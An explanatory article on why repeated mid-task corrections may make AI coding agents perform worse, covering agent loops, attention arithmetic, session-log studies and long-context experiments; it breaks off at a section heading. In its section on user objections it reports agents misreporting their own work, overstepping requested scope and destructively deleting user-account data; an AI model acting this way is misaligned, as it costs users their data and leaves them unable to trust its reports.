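# Why repeated mid-task corrections can make AI agents perform worse

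## Agents, context windows and mid-task corrections

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command line or a web browser, reads the results, and acts again until it has an answer. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write and edit programs this way. Users often send messages partway through a task to add a requirement, change an earlier request, or object to something the agent has just written. Such messages are called mid-task corrections, and directing an agent with them is called steering.

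A correction often brings an agent closer to what the user wants, but it also adds to the text the model works from, which still contains whatever was corrected. After several corrections, that text holds old instructions, new ones, and the work done under each. Vendors of coding agents suspect that this build-up makes their products perform worse, and Anthropic advises users to clear the conversation after two failed corrections of the same problem. Judging whether they are right requires some knowledge of how the text is assembled and how a model uses it.

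### The agent loop

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a command by itself. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the harness as the software that provides the tools and manages what the model reads.

Before the user's first request, a session already contains the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the agent's developer, and descriptions of the available tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex also adds the folders the agent may write to, the user's own standing instructions, the current folder and the type of command shell. The request goes at the end. The harness sends all of this to the model, which answers one token at a time. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a word.

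The model responds with either a message to the user, in which case the agent stops, or a tool call, such as a request to run the program's tests. The harness carries out any tool call, adds the call and its result to the end of the text, and sends the full text back to the model.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a user asking an agent to fix the failing tests for one file. The model first runs the tests, and three fail. It then reads the source file and the test file. In its third response, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which pass. Its fourth response is plain text reporting success. By then, the model's input contains the request, both test outputs, the source file as it was before the edit, and the edit itself. The first test output and the original source are out of date, even though nobody has corrected the agent.

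Vendors define "turn" differently. Bolin uses it for everything from a user's message to the agent's closing reply, which may include hundreds of tool calls. On Anthropic's page about the loop, each round trip between model and tools is a separate turn. Bolin's usage is more convenient for discussing corrections, with "step" for a single round trip.

A model's context is all the text it receives when it produces its next step. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the context can hold, and Bolin notes that both input and output count towards it. The context keeps growing until the session approaches that maximum, when current harnesses replace part of the conversation with a shorter summary, a process known as compaction.

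### Why a correction does not erase what it corrects

The model processes the whole context again at every step. According to Bolin, each new input in Codex starts with the entire previous input, unchanged, and adds the new material at the end. In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram, the agent reports that it has added one, and the user complains that the diagram lacks the bike shed. The harness appends the agent's report, then the complaint, and calls the model again. The original request, the first diagram and the agent's claim to have finished all stay in place in the context.

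Leaving earlier messages in the context saves money. Providers cache the computation for text they have already processed, but the cache works only while the beginning of the input stays identical. Changing an early message forces the provider to process everything after it again. Cached text still affects the output just as it would if the provider had processed it afresh. To preserve the cache, when a user changes the agent's permissions or working folder mid-task, Codex where possible adds a new message stating the change and leaves the outdated one in place.

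Deleting the old text would cause a different problem, because many corrections make no sense without it. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) encountered this problem in *SWE-WhatIf* when they tried to replay recorded coding sessions with different agents. A user's complaint that the agent committed a change too early does not apply to an agent that has not committed anything. They therefore had to model what each user wanted and which events led the user to raise or drop a request, rather than resend the recorded messages. "Undo that" is an extreme case, but even "use JSON instead" depends on an earlier sentence to specify what the JSON should contain.

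Bolin explains that each item in the context has a role, and that priority falls from system to developer to user to assistant. The first request and every later correction have the user role, so the format also doesn't rank a correction above the request it amends. The model has to work out from their wording and order which one now applies.

### Attention

How earlier text affects the next token is a matter of arithmetic. Current language models are mostly transformers, a neural-network design whose central operation is attention. A single attention unit, or head, compares the current position in the text with the positions up to and including it, and gives each position i a score, s_i. The score measures how well two lists of numbers match, one computed at the current position and one at position i, and training determines how the model computes both. The head then converts the scores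 into weights:

weight of position i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The exponential function, exp, makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum over all positions j makes the weights add up to 1. Each attention weight is therefore the fraction of influence that one position has on what this head computes next. The head's output is the weighted average of the information stored at all the positions.

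Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so their weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding a fourth position that also scores 2 raises the sum to 18.50. The first position's weight drops to 40%, the fourth also gets 40%, and the other two drop to 15% and 5%.

The same applies to an instruction that the user has replaced as to those older positions. A later message can score higher and reduce the old instruction's share of attention, but no finite score produces a weight of exactly zero. This is a limited claim, because a large model has many heads in each of many layers, some designs restrict certain layers to nearby text, and training can teach a model to recognise an old instruction as old, so that attending to it does no damage. The formula can't be used to predict whether an agent will follow the newest message, but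 it does show that no step in the calculation deletes an instruction when the user corrects it.

### Kinds of correction

Corrections differ in how much of the earlier text they leave valid. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, define three kinds for tests on web-browsing agents. An addition supplies a detail or requirement that the first request lacked. A revision changes something the user got wrong. A retraction withdraws a detail the user had given.

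An addition usually leaves the old request correct but incomplete. A revision replaces an earlier instruction or fact, but the old one stays in the context as a stale value. A retraction also leaves a stale value, arguably one that is harder to handle because nothing replaces it. The model has to behave as though a sentence were absent when it is still in the input.

In all three of these cases, the user changes the request. Users also push back when the request was fine but the agent's work was not. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of real coding sessions, sorts this sort of pushback into three categories, which are roughly corrections (the user asks for the work to be done differently), rejections (the user refuses it) and failure reports (the user reports that it does not run). "Correction" is a narrower term there than "mid-task correction" is here,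 which also covers new requirements and changes of plan. A failure report may contain only a pasted error message and no instruction, but it still shows the agent that its last attempt did not work, and both the attempt and the error remain in the context.

The two schemes overlap in practice. A user who looks at a finished CSV exporter and asks for JSON instead is both revising the request and rejecting the work.

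### Ways of delivering one

Baumann and colleagues count cases where a user halts the agent separately from cases where the user waits for it to finish and then objects. Current tools also let users send a message that reaches the model between two steps of the same turn.

Halting the agent is the bluntest way to correct it. In Claude Code, the Escape key cancels the running tool call at once, and the agent waits for its next instruction with the conversation so far still in its context. Before OpenAI's *fix* for repeated interrupted turns in Codex, the conversation history didn't record that the user had stopped the earlier work, so the model could resume that work and repeat actions, such as reopening requests to merge code. Codex now appends a hidden message that marks the turn as aborted, so an interruption adds text to the context even when the user types nothing.

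A Claude Code user can type a message and press Enter without stopping the agent. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, the harness holds the message until the running tool calls finish, then passes it to the model within the same turn. To send it sooner, the user can press Ctrl+Enter, which moves a running command into the background where possible and otherwise interrupts the turn. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* as of May 2026, Enter also adds new instructions to the current turn, while Tab saves them for the next one.

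Other products hold new messages until the end of the turn by default. GitHub's *Steering and queueing*, a guide for developers who build on its Copilot agent, describes two modes. The default, "enqueue", holds a message until the turn is over. "Immediate" inserts it as a new user message before the next call to the model, or moves it to the front of the queue if the turn ends first. In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor also held queued messages until the end of the turn and had a separate shortcut for sending at once, according to a reply in the thread *Cursor's queued message doesn't work well with Codex models* (2026) on its user forum.

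These defaults affect what ends up in the context. If "use JSON" arrives between steps, the agent may have written half a CSV exporter. If it waits until the end of the turn, the agent first finishes the exporter, tests it and summarizes it, and all of that comes before the correction in the context. One advantage of waiting is that users can change a queued message before it reaches the model. Claude Code users can take back queued messages and edit them, and Replit lets users of its agent edit, delete or reorder theirs, so a change of mind at this stage leaves no outdated instruction in the context.

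GitHub recommends delivering a correction immediately when an agent is actively doing the wrong thing. But it warns that several such messages in quick succession "can degrade turn quality", and it suggests aborting and starting fresh when the change of direction is large. It gives no measurements to support this advice.

### An example: the CSV export

A made-up session shows how the pieces accumulate. A user asks an agent to add a CSV export to a program. CSV is a plain-text table format that normally separates values with commas. The agent writes the export and alters an existing test to cover it. The user then switches to JSON, another format. The agent writes a JSON version that crashes on dates, then writes a second one. The user notices the altered test and tells the agent not to touch the existing tests, so the agent restores the old test and writes a new one for the JSON export.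 Finally, the user learns that the file has to open in a particular spreadsheet program and asks for CSV again, this time with semicolons.

The token counts in the table are invented but plausible. Each row covers a message and the work that followed it.

| User's message | What joins the context | Tokens added (invented) | Total (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add a CSV export." | System prompt, tool descriptions and project instructions (12,000); the request; source files; the comma-separated exporter; the edit to an existing test; test output | 30,000 | 30,000 |
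| "Use JSON instead." | The message; a JSON exporter that crashes; its error output; a working JSON exporter; a second edit to the same test | 14,000 | 44,000 |
| "Don't touch the existing tests." | The message; the restored test; a new test file for JSON; test output | 9,000 | 53,000 |
| "Go back to CSV, but with semicolons." | The message; the semicolon exporter; test output | 11,000 | 64,000 |

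The user's four messages total perhaps 40 tokens, well under a thousandth of the final context. The agent read or produced nearly everything else, much of it while following an instruction that no longer applies.

When the fourth message arrives, the context contains three instructions about format. The JSON instruction no longer applies. The first instruction applies only in part, because CSV is right again but the commas in the code written for it are wrong. The user's rule to leave existing tests alone, given while JSON was the plan, presumably still applies. Nothing in the context marks which of these instructions are current. The test rule has also become ambiguous, because the new JSON test will fail once the program exports CSV, and it is unclear whether a test the agent wrote only after the previous message counts as an existing one. If the user had known everything at the start,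 one sentence would have been enough: "Add a CSV export with semicolons and leave the existing tests alone."

Such a history could do harm in four ways. Its length alone could make the model worse at finding and using the parts that matter. The replaced instruction to use JSON could still influence the code the agent writes. If two instructions conflict, such as keeping every test unchanged and making every test pass, the agent could obey the wrong one. And the agent could copy the crashed exporter in its next attempt, because the exporter and its error message are still in the history.

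## How often people correct agents, and what session logs can show

The harm from repeated corrections depends partly on how many there are. A large public count comes from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues maintain. The developers who contributed sessions installed a logging tool from the company Entire.io, which saves each session alongside the code in a public GitHub repository (a project's files and their change history). By September 2026 the collection held nearly 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, with 229,000 user prompts. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. The participants are early adopters willing to publish their sessions, and 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository, so the figures may not apply to private company code.

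### Pushback in half of all turns

Baumann and colleagues used a small language model to label each user message, given the conversation before it, as a correction, a rejection, a failure report or none of these. In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in one of those three ways in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in a further 4.5%, for a total of about half of all turns. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in about 3% of turns. These rates stayed fairly stable between January and September 2026.

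The labels are rough. On 100 messages that two people also labelled, the model agreed with them 79% of the time about whether a message was pushback, so the true rate could be well above or below 45.7%. The category is also broad enough to include pasted error messages and changes of plan, where the agent may have done exactly what the user first asked.

Users seem to change the plan less often than they correct the agent's work. Among whole sessions sorted by user behaviour, the most common type was a user with a stable goal who corrects how the agent carries it out. Users who redirected the goal partway through accounted for 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, and 8.0% of the others. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a similar split for 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code. Users interrupted to supply missing technical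 context or a correction in 32% of cases, and to change requirements in 5%. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had what they needed, so the number of interruptions is a poor measure of the number of errors.

People sometimes interrupt an agent just as it is about to move from planning to writing code. In SWE-chat, the tool call that exits planning mode makes up 0.1% of all calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. A correction at that point leaves little outdated work in the context.

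### Frequent correction alongside success

A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the success of each session from 0 to 100 after reading the transcript, a summary of the tool calls and information about any committed code. It gave 87.5% of sessions a score of 50 or more, and the average was 73.2. A score of 50 is a low threshold, because the scoring instructions defined 50 to 69 as meaningful progress on the main goal with a significant part left unfinished or a known defect left in place.

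Even so, many sessions that ended reasonably well must have included corrections. If all the pushback came from the one in eight sessions that scored below 50, those sessions would have to contain nearly half of all turns, with pushback in every turn, including the opening request.

The ratings are probably too high, because the logging tool doesn't capture sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if such sessions made up 20% of the true total and all scored zero, the average would be 58.6. The ratings are also hard to use for studying corrections, because the scoring instructions count repeated corrections, and any sign that the user had to fight the agent, against the session. Heavily corrected sessions would therefore tend to score lower even if they produced equally good code.

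### What users object to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the objections themselves in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They combined an earlier, smaller release of SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions from another logging tool, SpecStory, making 20,574 sessions in total. A language model picked out episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer visibly objected. A second pass discarded nearly half of these because the quoted evidence did not support them, leaving 16,118. Two reviewers checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

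Most often, in 38.33% of episodes, the agent violated a constraint the developer had stated explicitly. In 26.95% it misread what the developer wanted. One developer asked for pagination and got a page that scrolled endlessly, then had to ask how to reach the next page. Agents misreported their own work in 22.58% of episodes and wrote faulty code in 17.82%. (An episode can have more than one label.) The harm to the developer was usually slight, limited in 90.50% of episodes to extra effort and lost trust.

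Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9.33% of episodes. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. That figure leaves out the more than 90% of episodes whose endings are unknown, so it doesn't show that pushback works nine times in ten. Agents corrected themselves in 2.99% of the visible resolutions. This is weak evidence that agents rarely catch their own mistakes, because the dataset included only episodes in which a developer had objected, which would leave out most mistakes that agents fixed without being told.

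### Lost context and conflicting instructions

On a simple account of how corrections do harm, they pile up until the instructions contradict each other or the agent loses track of what the user told it earlier. If that were the usual trouble, it ought to be visible in the causes that Tang and colleagues assigned:

| Cause | What it means | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following failure | The agent did not follow a clear instruction, and nothing more specific explains why | 36.49% |
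| Cannot determine | The log does not reveal the cause | 26.85% |
| Underspecified instruction | The request was ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent | 15.36% |
| Premature action | The agent acted before looking at enough of the project | 11.11% |
| Scope overreach | The agent did more than the developer asked | 9.47% |
| Context loss | The agent's output clashed with something established earlier in the conversation | 4.30% |
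| Default-driven override | The agent's usual practice won out over a stated preference | 2.44% |

Context loss is among the least common categories. Inconsistent instructions originally had their own category, but it contained only 0.11% of episodes, so the researchers merged it into underspecified instructions.

These figures are evidence against the idea that contradictory instructions are the main reason users object. In a large share of episodes, the developer stated a clear rule and the agent broke it. Most sessions are also too short for many instructions to accumulate. The median session had three user messages when the agent ran in a code editor and five when it ran from the command line. Command-line sessions were longer and had fewer episodes per user message (0.051 against 0.132), but broken constraints made up a larger share of those episodes (49.49% against 32.26%). The two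 settings also differ in agents and tasks, so these comparisons provide little evidence about the effect of length.

The low figures don't refute the account, though, because the largest class is a catch-all. Suppose an agent keeps writing CSV after the user has asked for JSON. An annotator could reasonably label this an instruction-following failure, since the agent didn't follow a clear instruction. They wouldn't label the instructions inconsistent, because the user had changed the request. But the transcript can't show whether the old instruction drew the model back to CSV, because it doesn't record what happened inside the model, such as its attention weights.

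One of the published episodes has the same ambiguity. A developer wanted passwordless login, and the agent destroyed existing data by reconfiguring the service that stores user accounts. The developer objected, and the agent then made a change that would have deleted the accounts again. The episode is labeled an instruction-following failure, but the log fits two explanations. The first attempt, which was in the conversation, may have made the model more likely to repeat it, or the model may never have understood which settings trigger a deletion.

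The labelling method also makes distant causes hard to find. The model that assigned causes worked from a description of each episode and a few quoted messages, so it could easily miss an old instruction outside those quotes. Agents may also follow rules in project files whose contents aren't in the log, so the log wouldn't show a clash between such a file and the user's message. Human annotators chose the same cause in 65% of the cases they both labelled, their lowest agreement on any question.

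### Hard tasks cause both corrections and failures

Neither Baumann and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues report how success rates differ between sessions with few corrections and sessions with many. Such a comparison would be difficult to interpret because agents make more errors on hard tasks, which leads to more corrections, and those sessions are also more likely to fail. Task difficulty can therefore produce a link between corrections and failure even if neither affects the other, a problem statisticians call confounding.

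A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Agents complete 90% of 100 easy tasks and 50% of 100 hard ones, whether or not users correct them. Users correct the agent repeatedly on 20 of the easy tasks and 80 of the hard ones. The heavily corrected sessions succeed 58% of the time (18 easy and 40 hard, out of 100), and the rest succeed 82% of the time (72 easy and 10 hard, out of 100). The gap of 24 percentage points comes entirely from the difference in task difficulty.

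*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) found a real case of this with session length. The study analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 programming tasks, with no user stepping in. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But the result reversed when runs on the same task were compared. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. This second comparison is between different agents, and better agents may simply do more checking. Neither comparison isolates what extra length does to one agent on one task.

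Problems also carry over between sessions, which hints at confounding. Tang and colleagues found that when a session had at least one episode of the kind they studied, the next session in the same repository had one with probability 0.519, compared with 0.336 after a session without any. A new session normally begins with an empty conversation, so old corrections in the context are an unlikely explanation. The same difficult code, an unfixed bug or the user's habits seem more plausible. Malformed commands were the most persistent problem, recurring in the next session at about four times the usual rate. In one example, the agent joined two commands with a symbol that the user's shell did not accept, and the user will probably have the same shell in the next session.

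The user's skill is another confounder, and it can bias results in the opposite direction. If the people who correct most are also the most skilled, a plain comparison could make corrections look helpful. Anthropic found that people who have had around 10 Claude Code sessions interrupt the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users do so in about 9%. Skilled users also get better results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions and compares people doing similar work of similar estimated value. Novices at a task reached verified success, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests or committed work, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate skill or above. Controlling for the study's skill rating doesn't remove this confounder, because the model that assigned the rating took into account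 whether the user tended to correct the agent.

The same study looked separately at sessions that ran into trouble, meaning an error, a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing or a dissatisfied user. Only 4% of novices' troubled sessions and 15% of experts' ended in verified success. But 60% of novices' troubled sessions, and about 80% of those by users with intermediate or higher skill, still achieved part of what the user wanted. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Anthropic cautions that experts get into trouble less often, so when they do, the problem is probably harder. The estimated value of a troubled session roughly doubles from the lowest skill level to the highest.

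An agent's success can also affect how often people correct it. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. Fewer interventions may have helped raise the success rate, but people also have less to correct when an agent is more capable.

Ikram, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Principal Trait Analysis*, tried to adjust for difficulty statistically, using 2,774 SWE-chat sessions. Outcomes were better when users gave the agent specific, limited tasks, and worse when they supplied evidence of failures and left the agent to interpret it. The second result gives little support to the idea that failed attempts in the context do harm, because people supply such evidence mostly when something has already gone wrong, and the outcome measure,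 SWE-chat's success score, tends to penalise sessions when things go wrong. Developers' earlier success accounted for 6.3% of the variation in scores, and adding the behaviours raised this only to 9.7% at most.

Researchers can separate the effect of a correction from the reason for it only if the same agent attempts the same task with and without the correction. A recorded session includes only one of those attempts, but researchers can use recorded sessions to build simulated users for controlled tests, as in *SWE-Together* (2026).

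## What a longer context costs by itself

The simplest controlled test of context length involves no corrections. Researchers give a model a task on its own, then the same task with unrelated text added, and compare the scores. The difference in scores depends on the content of the added text as well as its length.

These tests use contexts that fit inside the window, so the model receives every word. Once a session outgrows the window, the harness has to cut or summarise earlier text, and the model may fail because it no longer has the information it needs. The CSV session described earlier ended at 64,000 tokens, or 6.4% of a one-million-token window, so its user could make many more corrections before reaching that limit.

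### Dilution of attention

The attention formula suggests one way for length to do harm. Suppose one position holds the instruction the model needs, and its score is 8 higher than that of each of N other positions, which all score the same. The formula then simplifies to:

weight of the relevant position = exp(8) / (exp(8) + N) ≈ 2,981 / (2,981 + N)

With 1,000 other positions, the relevant one gets a weight of about 0.75. With 10,000 it gets 0.23, and with 100,000 only 0.03. The instruction still matches the current position just as well, but the head's output becomes mostly an average of irrelevant text, an effect known as dilution.

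Real models do better than this single head, partly because the gap in scores can grow beyond 8. Keeping the weight at 0.75 requires a gap of ln(3N), which is 8.0 for 1,000 positions, 10.3 for 10,000 and 12.6 for 100,000. A context ten times longer therefore needs a gap only 2.3 larger, and a model can learn to produce one through training on long texts. The other positions also vary in score, and if most of them score far below the closest competitors, they add little to the sum even if there are many of them. A model also has many heads in many layers, so one head that picks out the instruction can pass it on while later layers give little weight to the diluted output of the others.

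Text that resembles the relevant instruction is harder to ignore. If three outdated instructions score as high as the current one, the current one gets at most a quarter of the total weight, even in a very short context.

### Losses despite perfect recall

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do worse on long inputs for reasons other than failing to find the information they need. They took short problems, including arithmetic word problems, multiple-choice questions and small programming tasks, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the evidence needed to solve each problem and the question. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and accepted only an exact match.

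Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly when filler lengthened the input to 30,000 tokens, the same number as without filler. But its accuracy in answering those problems fell by 24.2%, even though the input took up less than a quarter of its context window.

The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. The losses generally shrank but did not disappear. Next they masked the filler, forcing its attention weight to exactly zero. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy still fell from 57.3% to 7.3% on the programming tasks, and from 97% to 47% on a task that only required adding three numbers from a list. Mistral 7B, another small open model, lost between 7.9 and 34 percentage points depending on the task.

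Dilution can't explain the masked losses, because the masked positions received no attention weight. But the evidence and the question were still 30,000 positions apart, and Du and colleagues suspect that training had left the models with a positional bias. Distance does not seem to be the full explanation either. When the evidence was right next to the question and the blank spaces came before both, accuracy still dropped by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. The models could attend to the spaces in that test, however, so neither experiment rules out both dilution and distance.

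In a further experiment, the model recited the evidence and then solved the problem from its recital, without the long input. On word problems with 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored with no filler. Mistral could evidently retrieve the evidence and use it, but the long input made it worse at solving the problems. The method depends on an accurate recital, which is harder to get when the relevant facts are scattered through a long session.

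Larger commercial models mostly lost less accuracy. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the word problems and 1 point on the multiple-choice questions, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the word problems. A Claude Sonnet model fell 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions, to 14.6%. Random guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so missing or unreadable answers probably contributed to the drop.

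### Position and similar text

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) reported that models used information less well when it was near the middle of a long context than at either end. In *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), the effect of position depended on the task. When models answered questions about a sentence hidden at one of 11 positions in filler text, its position had no notable effect. But when they copied out one word repeated up to 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in the sequence, they placed the different word most accurately if it came near the beginning.

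Hong, Troynikov and Huber work at Chroma, which sells retrieval software and so has an interest in showing that long contexts are a problem. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. In the hidden-sentence tests, they kept the question and the sentence fixed and varied only the amount of filler. Performance fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question was less similar in meaning to the sentence that answered it.

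They also added misleading sentences that resembled the answer. One question asked for the best writing advice the author received from a college classmate. The misleading sentences included advice from a professor, and advice from a classmate that the author no longer thought was the best. One such sentence lowered scores, four lowered them further, and the effect grew as the context got longer. This test is closer to a corrected session than a test with unrelated filler, because an old instruction and its replacement usually share most of their wording.

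Models did better when Hong and colleagues shuffled the sentences in the filler essays than when they left the essays intact, and nobody has established why. If coherent filler makes the task harder, tests with random filler may underestimate how hard a real session is.

A more realistic test used 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Models answered each question once with a history of about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did better with the short version. Letting them reason at length before answering raised scores on both versions, but a gap remained. Claude models had the largest gap, mostly because they declined to answer when unsure. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the history didn't give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting. This comparison measures more than length, because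 the short version also removes the need to search for the relevant parts. People had already picked out the right 300 tokens, which a user who clears a conversation may not manage to do.

### Repeating the task

Instructions from the start of a session can lose their effect even when the model doesn't have to search for anything. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 198 graduate-level science questions, each preceded by up to 64,000 tokens of conversation. When that conversation was unrelated chat and the task description came just before the question, most of the loss in accuracy appeared early. GPT-4o scored 52.4% with no prior conversation, 45.3% with 4,000 tokens and 45.8% with 64,000. If dilution were the only cause, accuracy should have declined steadily.

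The losses were greater when the task description appeared only at the top. In this version, the earlier conversation consisted of answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as history and law. Hankache and colleagues then repeated the description just before the final question, and most of the loss disappeared:

| Model | No earlier conversation | 64,000 tokens, task at top only | 64,000 tokens, task repeated |
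|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 36.5% | 31.5% | 34.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 41.2% | 19.0% | 36.2% |
| Gemini Flash | 47.6% | 12.8% | 43.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 54.5% | 46.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 35.5% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.1% | 20.5% | 41.6% |

For the GPT and Gemini models, repetition recovered at least 85% of the loss, averaged over the two longest contexts. The main cause of the loss was formatting errors. Models often chose the right option but wrote it in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, even though every earlier answer used the correct format. Much of the drop therefore came from neglecting an instruction, and is weak evidence about how well the models could still do science.

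That makes the result more relevant to agents, because a user may also tell an agent "Don't touch the existing tests" once and expect it to follow that instruction for the rest of the session. A correction that restates the requirements that still apply may work better than one that mentions only the change, although Hankache and colleagues tested older models on question answering, not on agent tasks.

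### Extra text before each step

Agents also have to track things that change as they work, such as which files they have edited. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) studied a very simple case of this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model received 400 records one at a time. For each, it wrote how many records it had processed so far, copied a code and added two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it was supposed to report a duplicate instead. Its answers, including any mistakes, stayed in the context.

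Without extra text, the count was correct at all 8,000 steps on each of two machines. When Serval put a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes in front of every record, the count went wrong in 20 of 20 runs on both machines. Errors in copying the code and adding the numbers remained about as rare, occurring on the main machine in 0.58% of applicable steps with the block and 0.77% without it. On the other machine, the data are compatible with an increase of up to 62% in those errors, which would still be tiny beside the effect on the count.

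Total length is an unlikely cause of the miscounts. Each block disappeared from the context after its step, so at step 100 the input was only about 800 tokens longer with the block than without it (6,668 against 5,861). By step 400, the runs without blocks had grown well past that length and still contained no miscounts. Serval suggests that the block may instead have disrupted the layout of the text, making it harder for the model to continue from its previous count, but could not confirm this. The model did depend on the count in its history. When Serval added 10 to one of the model's recorded counts, all 20 runs continued from the wrong number.

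Reminding the model of the exact count before each record prevented the errors. Over 200 steps with the irrelevant blocks, the count failed in none of 20 runs with the reminder, 15 without it, and 19 with neutral text of the same length. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of 15 runs that received one, 8 returned to the correct count for at least five steps, but 4 of those later lost it again.

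Repeating the full rules before every record had the opposite effect. All eight runs on the main machine made a mistake about duplicates within 25 steps, and six also lost count. This conflicts with the general rule that users should keep repeating the task. However, Hankache and colleagues repeated the description only once, before the final question, whereas Serval inserted the rules at every step, with Qwen3-8B's step-by-step reasoning turned off. The evidence better supports giving the model a short, accurate summary of the current state than repeatedly pasting in the full instructions. That requires a person or program to track the state, which the test program did in this experiment.

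### Errors that stay in the files

Errors can build up even without a long conversation. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields. Each edit came with a second instruction to reverse it. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by category and then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original, so any difference counted as damage. Every edit took place in a new session, so the models never saw a growing conversation.

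After 20 edits, the three strongest models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had damaged about 25% of the content on average. Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits for four GPT models, and errors kept accumulating in all of them, though more slowly. GPT-5.4 ended with a score of 58.7%, where 100% means an intact document. Round trips that lost at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the damage, and many others left the document almost unchanged.

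Irrelevant text lowered scores slightly at first, and by more as the number of edits grew. The models normally received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that they didn't need. Removing these raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20. Scores were also lower for larger documents. After 20 edits, they were 59.9% for documents of about 10,000 tokens and 91.4% for those of 1,000 tokens, but larger documents also require more editing, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

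The outlook is better for coding agents, because 17 of the 19 models handled Python files essentially without loss. In fields where models do cause damage, clearing the conversation would not repair it, because the models began every edit with an empty conversation and the errors were already in the documents they received.

### Long-context scores in 2026

The best models have become much better at finding the right passage in a very long context. In MRCR, a common test, a model reads a long conversation containing several similar requests and must reproduce the answer to a particular one, such as the third. In the version with eight similar requests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports 100% for contexts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% for 512,000 to one million. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. For the longer range, the model comparison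 website CodingFleet lists 36.6% for GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Models still do worse with longer contexts on tasks that require many steps across the whole context. In GraphWalks, a model receives a long list of links in a network and has to trace outwards from a starting point. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on this task at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at one million, according to Agentpedia, a website about AI coding tools. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. On a simpler GraphWalks task, which asks only for the nodes that link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at one million tokens. Hong and colleagues point out that a longer GraphWalks input contains a larger network, which makes the problem itself harder, so context length alone doesn't explain all of the decline on the harder task.

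None of these scores measure whether the newest models still lose accuracy on a short problem when unrelated text surrounds it. The clearest evidence of that loss comes from small or older models. The masking experiment requires access to a model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give outside researchers for their leading models. On retrieval alone, a current frontier model should have little trouble finding the request for semicolons in a 64,000-token CSV session, but it should find the outdated request for JSON just as easily.

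## Why replaced instructions keep influencing the agent

A model that can find both the old request for JSON and the newer one for CSV still has to act on the right one. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) use the term "stale binding" for an answer that gives an earlier value of the right variable. If a user's meal preference changes from gluten-free to Mediterranean, "gluten-free" is a stale binding. Answering with the user's taste in music confuses two variables, so unlike a stale binding, that error can't be blamed on the correction.

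### The overwrite task

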